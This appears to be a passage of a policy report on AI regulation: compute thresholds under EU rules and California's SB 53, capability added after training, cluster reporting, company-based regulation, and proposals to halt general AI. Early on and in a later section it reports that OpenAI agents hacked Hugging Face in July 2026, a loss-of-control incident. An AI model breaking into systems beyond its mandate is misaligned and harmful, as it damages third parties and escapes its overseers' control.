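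The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs is ten times lower and would cover many of these models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic now favours that threshold for large developers and expects it to bring in more of its own models, so some of them must lie between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The Commission can designate models that fall below 10²⁵, and Anthropic's own framework applies regardless of compute.

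In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blamed reliance on the compute test, according to IT之家.

The hack may also not have been severe enough to count under SB 53. The law treats a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. Other harm generally counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A break-in that hurt nobody might fail that test whatever the size of the model, so lowering the compute threshold would not be enough to cover it. The EU's incident rules are broader. Herbosch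 (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the hack was reportable under those rules, though future incidents may not be.

### Capability added after training

Even a perfect count of training compute would leave out what happens to a model after training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a growing share of progress comes from "non-model gains", improvements that don't depend on a better base model. They describe three kinds.

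Inference gain comes from spending more computing power on each answer. With one such method, a Qwen model with only 4 billion weights performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. None of this adds to training compute. A company could have a model with 100 billion weights write a trillion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10²³ operations, and its position under the thresholds would not change. (The EU guidelines do count operations used to generate text that a developer then trains on.)

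Systems gain comes from the tools and software around a model. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Asset gain comes from something the original developer didn't have, such as classified data or special hardware. Goemans and colleagues also expect gains from putting models into robots.

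These gains give narrow companies another way to contribute. A code editor's maker could turn an existing model into a much better programmer, or a robot maker could give one the ability to handle objects, without training a general model. Under the rules above, the original developer would keep its duties, but the company that added the new ability might have none. The EU has separate duties for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, mainly delayed these duties. They also depend on what a system is for, so a general increase in ability would not trigger them.

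Goemans and colleagues give striking examples but don't measure what share of recent progress came from non-model gains. They also accept that most products built on a frontier model don't advance the frontier, and that better base models make non-model gains larger. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which might benefit if regulators paid more attention to other companies. But they want to keep the rules on models and add to them. The coding and robotics examples also fit their argument well.

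Chip controls work better here than compute thresholds, because a company needs chips to run a model as well as to train one. A Chinese robot maker that wanted to run a general model on thousands of advanced GPUs would need a licence for them even if it never trained a model.

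## Whether oversight should reach beyond frontier developers

The case for extending AI rules to companies outside the frontier has four premises, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. Narrow markets feed general-purpose capability.
2. Officials who rely on current rules find out late.
3. Finding out late costs something that earlier notice would save.
4. Officials could get earlier notice at an acceptable cost.

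### Do narrow markets still feed general AI?

Gaming cards, voice search and High-Flyer's trading profits all contributed to general-purpose AI, but the largest contribution from narrow markets like these may be over. A new rule would apply to future markets, so extending oversight to other industries might come too late to cover most of it. AI customers now bring NVIDIA far more revenue than gamers do, so they pay for most of the improvements they use. Frontier developers also pay for their own methods and training data.

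Companies still move money and computing capacity from narrow product markets into general-purpose AI. Meituan and Xiaomi both released large models in 2025, and robots may contribute something new. But recent entrants have increased the number of developers more than they have advanced the frontier. Llama 3 and DeepSeek's R1, for example, both came out after comparable models from OpenAI. By tracking markets such as food delivery, officials would therefore learn little about when the most capable model will arrive, but they would learn more about how many companies could soon train a model that is dangerous but not the best.

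### The training run as a checkpoint

So far, every route from a narrow product to general-purpose AI has ended in a large training run or a widely used model, and regulators can apply rules at either point. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains why lawmakers like rules based on training compute. Compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and the largest runs cost so much that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that large runs need scarce chips and energy, so regulators can track who is scaling up and roughly predict what the next model can do.

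The checkpoint works only while dangerous models need large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in about four years, and a trading fund with 10,000 A100s could train it in nine days.

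Lawmakers could improve oversight of frontier developers instead of extending it to more industries. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can already change its thresholds, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. It wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, develop a definition of frontier models based on capabilities. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI whose rules would bind all frontier developers. The Cato Institute cites FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, as a precedent.

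Neither change would let officials identify a trading fund that hasn't trained a general model yet. High-Flyer had its 10,000-GPU cluster about two years before it set up DeepSeek, and officials would not have learned of the cluster any sooner with a better definition of a frontier model.

### What officials could do with two more years

Earlier notice helps only if somebody can act on it. There is no known disaster that regulators would have prevented by learning sooner about a games company, a video feed or a trading fund. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which AI regulators already knew well. Officials who also oversee food-delivery firms have less time for OpenAI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect regulators to be short of time, attention and technical competence, and want them to concentrate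 on the largest developers.

The Chinese fund High-Flyer built its cluster the year before the United States restricted exports of such chips. If American officials had known that the fund was assembling one of China's largest clusters, they might have acted sooner. That would have served US policy, but it might also have deprived researchers everywhere of the cheaper methods that DeepSeek went on to publish.

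The better argument for early notice is that some steps are irreversible. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a duty that begins on release comes too late to prevent it. Scher and colleagues argue similarly that developers cannot reliably predict when a model in training will become dangerous, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as anyone who might train another. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes", which means giving governments the ability to slow AI down in case stronger evidence of danger appears. To slow it down, they would almost certainly need to know who has the chips.

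Oversight beyond frontier developers would be useful only in an emergency, so the lack of past disasters is weak evidence against it, though not evidence for it. The value of earlier notice depends on how dangerous models from less well-known companies will become, and the history of gaming cards and video feeds isn't enough to determine that.

### Twenty-three alarms

Most competition in narrow markets produces nothing that general-purpose AI can use. Suppose officials watch 100 narrow markets, of which five will make an important contribution, and have a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. These numbers are invented, since nobody has counted such markets. The test flags four of the five markets that matter and wrongly flags 19 of the other 95. Only four of the 23 flagged markets, or 17%, matter, and the officials still miss one that does.

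A second test, equally accurate and applied only to the flagged markets, would leave about three real alarms and four false ones. But officials would now miss nearly two of the five markets that matter. The improvement also depends on the two tests making unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both rely on the same experts and company documents.

Even 80% may be too high, because the people closest to these inventions often failed to foresee their reuse. The companies that competed to draw better water in games weren't secretly working on AI. Andrew Ng did not expect Baidu's speech research to lead where it did. If inventors foresee reuse as rarely as Bresnahan argued, officials with less information will probably do worse.

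The cost of the false alarms depends on how officials respond. If each alarm leads to a $100,000 review, all 23 cost $2.3 million, which a government might reasonably pay. If each leads to a delay that costs an industry $50 million, the 19 false alarms waste $950 million. Officials can also avoid much of the guesswork by recording existing assets, such as large clusters, instead of predicting which markets will matter, because they can count a company's chips even if the company doesn't yet know how it will use them.

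### Four proposals applied to past cases

Governments could get earlier notice in at least four ways. They could require owners to report large computing clusters whatever their purpose, regulate companies instead of models, test products from outside the frontier laboratories, or employ forecasters. The table shows whether each would have alerted officials to past cases, assuming that owners report clusters capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second and that regulation covers companies spending at least $1 billion a year on general AI.

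| Case | Cluster reports | Regulation by company | Capability tests | Forecasting unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards and AlexNet | No | No | No | Very unlikely |
| Google's chip for voice search | Perhaps | No | No | Possibly |
| The transformer, from translation | No | Probably not | No | Very unlikely |
| Meta's chip order for Reels | Yes | Only once it spent heavily on Llama | No | Possibly |
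| High-Flyer's cluster | Yes | No | No | Unlikely |
| Coding agents | Yes | Yes, for the largest sellers | Yes | Yes |

Which clusters must be reported depends heavily on the threshold. AlexNet's two cards could do about 3 × 10¹² operations a second, High-Flyer's cluster 3 × 10¹⁸, and each of the two clusters Meta built for Llama 3 about 2.4 × 10¹⁹. The revoked US threshold of 10²⁰ would have missed all of them. A threshold of 10¹⁸, equal to about 1,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, would have caught High-Flyer's and Meta's clusters. Scher and colleagues would lower the threshold to the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and would include chips not designed for AI that work well for it. That threshold is still about 5,000 times the speed of AlexNet's cards, so it would have missed them too.

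Lower thresholds bring in many more owners with no interest in general AI, such as university laboratories and drug companies. They are also harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a hidden data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. A register would also show officials which companies could train a large model, but give them little idea of which ones planned to. For example, High-Flyer would have truthfully listed its purpose as "trading", and Meta as "recommendations".

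*Regulation by company.* Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to any company that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Companies change more slowly than models, so lawmakers would have to update such a rule less often than one based on models. Covered companies could report on their riskiest work at regular intervals, so nobody would have to decide whether an altered model counts as new. The rules could also cover dangers that have little to do with any one model, such as a spy stealing a new training method.

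A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators have long treated companies under common control as one, and that cheating would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

This proposal does little to reveal general-purpose capability that develops through narrow products, because it covers only research aimed at models with a wide range of intellectual abilities and expressly leaves narrow systems aside. Lawmakers could drop that condition and count all spending on AI, which would bring in companies that run big video feeds and probably some robotaxi companies. The broader rule would still miss High-Flyer, whose cluster cost about $155 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to companies behind the frontier. They have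 no very good answer to this, though they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

Periodic capability tests of products would have found nothing in most of the cases. A graphics card has no abilities to test, and a test of Google's translation system in 2017 would have shown only that it translated well. Tests are more promising for products that add new abilities to an existing general model, such as a code editor or a household robot. Goemans and colleagues suggest that the companies behind such products could test them much as model developers do now, but admit that it is hard to pick out the few products that matter from so many.

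It is also hard to know what to test. Wang and colleagues note that standard tests of general ability often don't resemble the work people use models for. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers also have a reason to avoid discovering a dangerous ability if the discovery triggers legal duties. Governments might need new powers too. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute tests companies' models only on a voluntary basis.

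A small forecasting unit would cost little and require nothing of companies. It would probably have missed the oldest cases, and even a good team could have been confidently wrong about later ones. Baidu's 2017 study found that language modelling improved most slowly with more data, so forecasters relying on it might well have told ministers to watch speech and images. A team that read about GPT-3 in 2020 would have had a better chance of guessing what Meta might do with spare chips. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is most promising for gains from using more computing power on each answer, because researchers have found regular trends there, and much less promising for gains from secret data or special equipment.

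Cluster reports and forecasting would work better together. A forecaster with a list of large clusters could estimate how many companies could train a given model within a month, and a regulator could use that estimate to decide when to lower a threshold. Neither would have helped in 2012, when two gaming graphics cards were enough to train a leading model.

### What wider rules could cost

The spillovers that complicate oversight also make AI cheaper and let new companies compete. Cheap gaming cards gave three people in Toronto a chance against the largest technology companies. High-Flyer's profits paid for DeepSeek, and ByteDance soon matched DeepSeek's low prices. Google's chips gave other developers an alternative to NVIDIA's.

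Compliance costs are hardest on small companies. If reports and audits cost $2 million a year, a laboratory with a $10 million budget would spend a fifth of it on them, while Meta would barely notice the expense. Goemans and colleagues warn that licences for companies could favour established firms over newcomers. Such rules could also deter a food delivery company that might otherwise compete with OpenAI.

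If new rules discouraged research, the public could lose more than the companies would. Lucking and colleagues' estimates imply that a $100 million drop in research would cost companies about $14 million a year and the whole economy about $58 million a year. These are averages for all kinds of research, so the loss from any particular rule could be much smaller or larger.

Requiring a one-page report on a computing cluster would discourage very little development, while requiring a licence for every AI product could discourage a lot. But benefits and dangers can spread in the same way. A free model that helps a small hospital is also available to a criminal, and no rule aimed at chips or companies can restrict it to the hospital.

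### Banning general AI and keeping narrow AI

Some campaigners and researchers want to stop general-purpose AI from advancing beyond a certain point while letting companies continue to develop self-driving cars, medical tools and other specialised products. Their main aim is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all intellectual tasks. If developing narrow products also advances general capability, the permitted work could gradually undermine the ban.

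Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, would put the strictest rules on AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and expert-level ability. A self-driving car acts by itself but does only one job, so it would face lighter rules. Aguirre also treats AlphaFold as narrow, whereas Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, so the rules would need to define "narrow" carefully. He would also set a hard cap of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. To enforce these limits, he proposes that large computing clusters stop working unless they regularly receive permission to continue.

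Aguirre would limit chips and models but would not generally ban research into better methods, so his plan depends heavily on narrow work not producing general capability. He acknowledges that pushing hard on autonomy, generality or ability tends to increase the other two, and that better algorithms could make the limits too high or even irrelevant. He answers that governments could lower the limits, that heavy legal liability would discourage companies from building the riskiest systems, and that even temporary limits would gain time.

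*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the staff of the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. It describes most AI development as beneficial, but argues that banning only superintelligence itself would come too late, because nobody can predict how intelligent an advanced AI will be before it exists. The plan would therefore also ban some earlier steps, such as building AI that improves other AI. It would require licences for large training runs and data centres, and channel the most advanced work through a single international body.

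Even small spillovers would add up over a 20-year ban. Suppose the narrow work it allowed made general training 25% more efficient each year, far below the threefold gain that Scher and colleagues cite. After 20 years, a developer could get about 87 times as much from the same amount of compute. Regulators would have to keep lowering their limits to keep the ban as effective as it was at the start.

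MIRI's draft treaty is the strictest of the three. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than it took to train DeepSeek's V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Owners would have to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100s and let inspectors monitor it, whatever they used it for. Large data centres could stay where they are, but some smaller clusters might have to move into them. The treaty would also ban or control research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, and could extend those restrictions to consumer hardware that trained AI too well, possibly including the next generation of gaming cards.

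Scher and colleagues thus take hardware spillovers seriously, but they rely on officials to separate narrow research from general research. The treaty permits and encourages work on specific applications as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. The transformer would have been hard to classify in 2017, because its inventors had tested it mainly on translation. Training the largest version took about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a four-hundredth of the level at which inspections would begin. Yet Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, so misclassifying it as narrow research could have let through the equivalent of about two years of ordinary progress.

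The approved list would reduce the damage, since nobody could legally use a new technique in a larger run until officials had cleared it. Officials could also reclassify a line of research once they understood its importance, though by then the method might already be public.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that if governments limited only computing power, better algorithms would offset the limit. They add that the restrictions could do negligible damage outside AI. They estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track many of them. They answer the objection that such monitoring could help authoritarian governments by arguing that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. They also accept that no government is ready to sign an agreement, and suggest starting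 with smaller steps.

Their treaty could also let self-driving companies exceed the 10²⁴ limit under supervision. On the evidence so far, this is one of the safer exemptions, because more than a decade of expensive work on driving has contributed little to general-purpose AI. But some of the newest driving models are built on general-purpose models and trained on a wide range of videos. An inspector would have to decide from the code and data whether a company was improving its model's driving, its general capability, or both.
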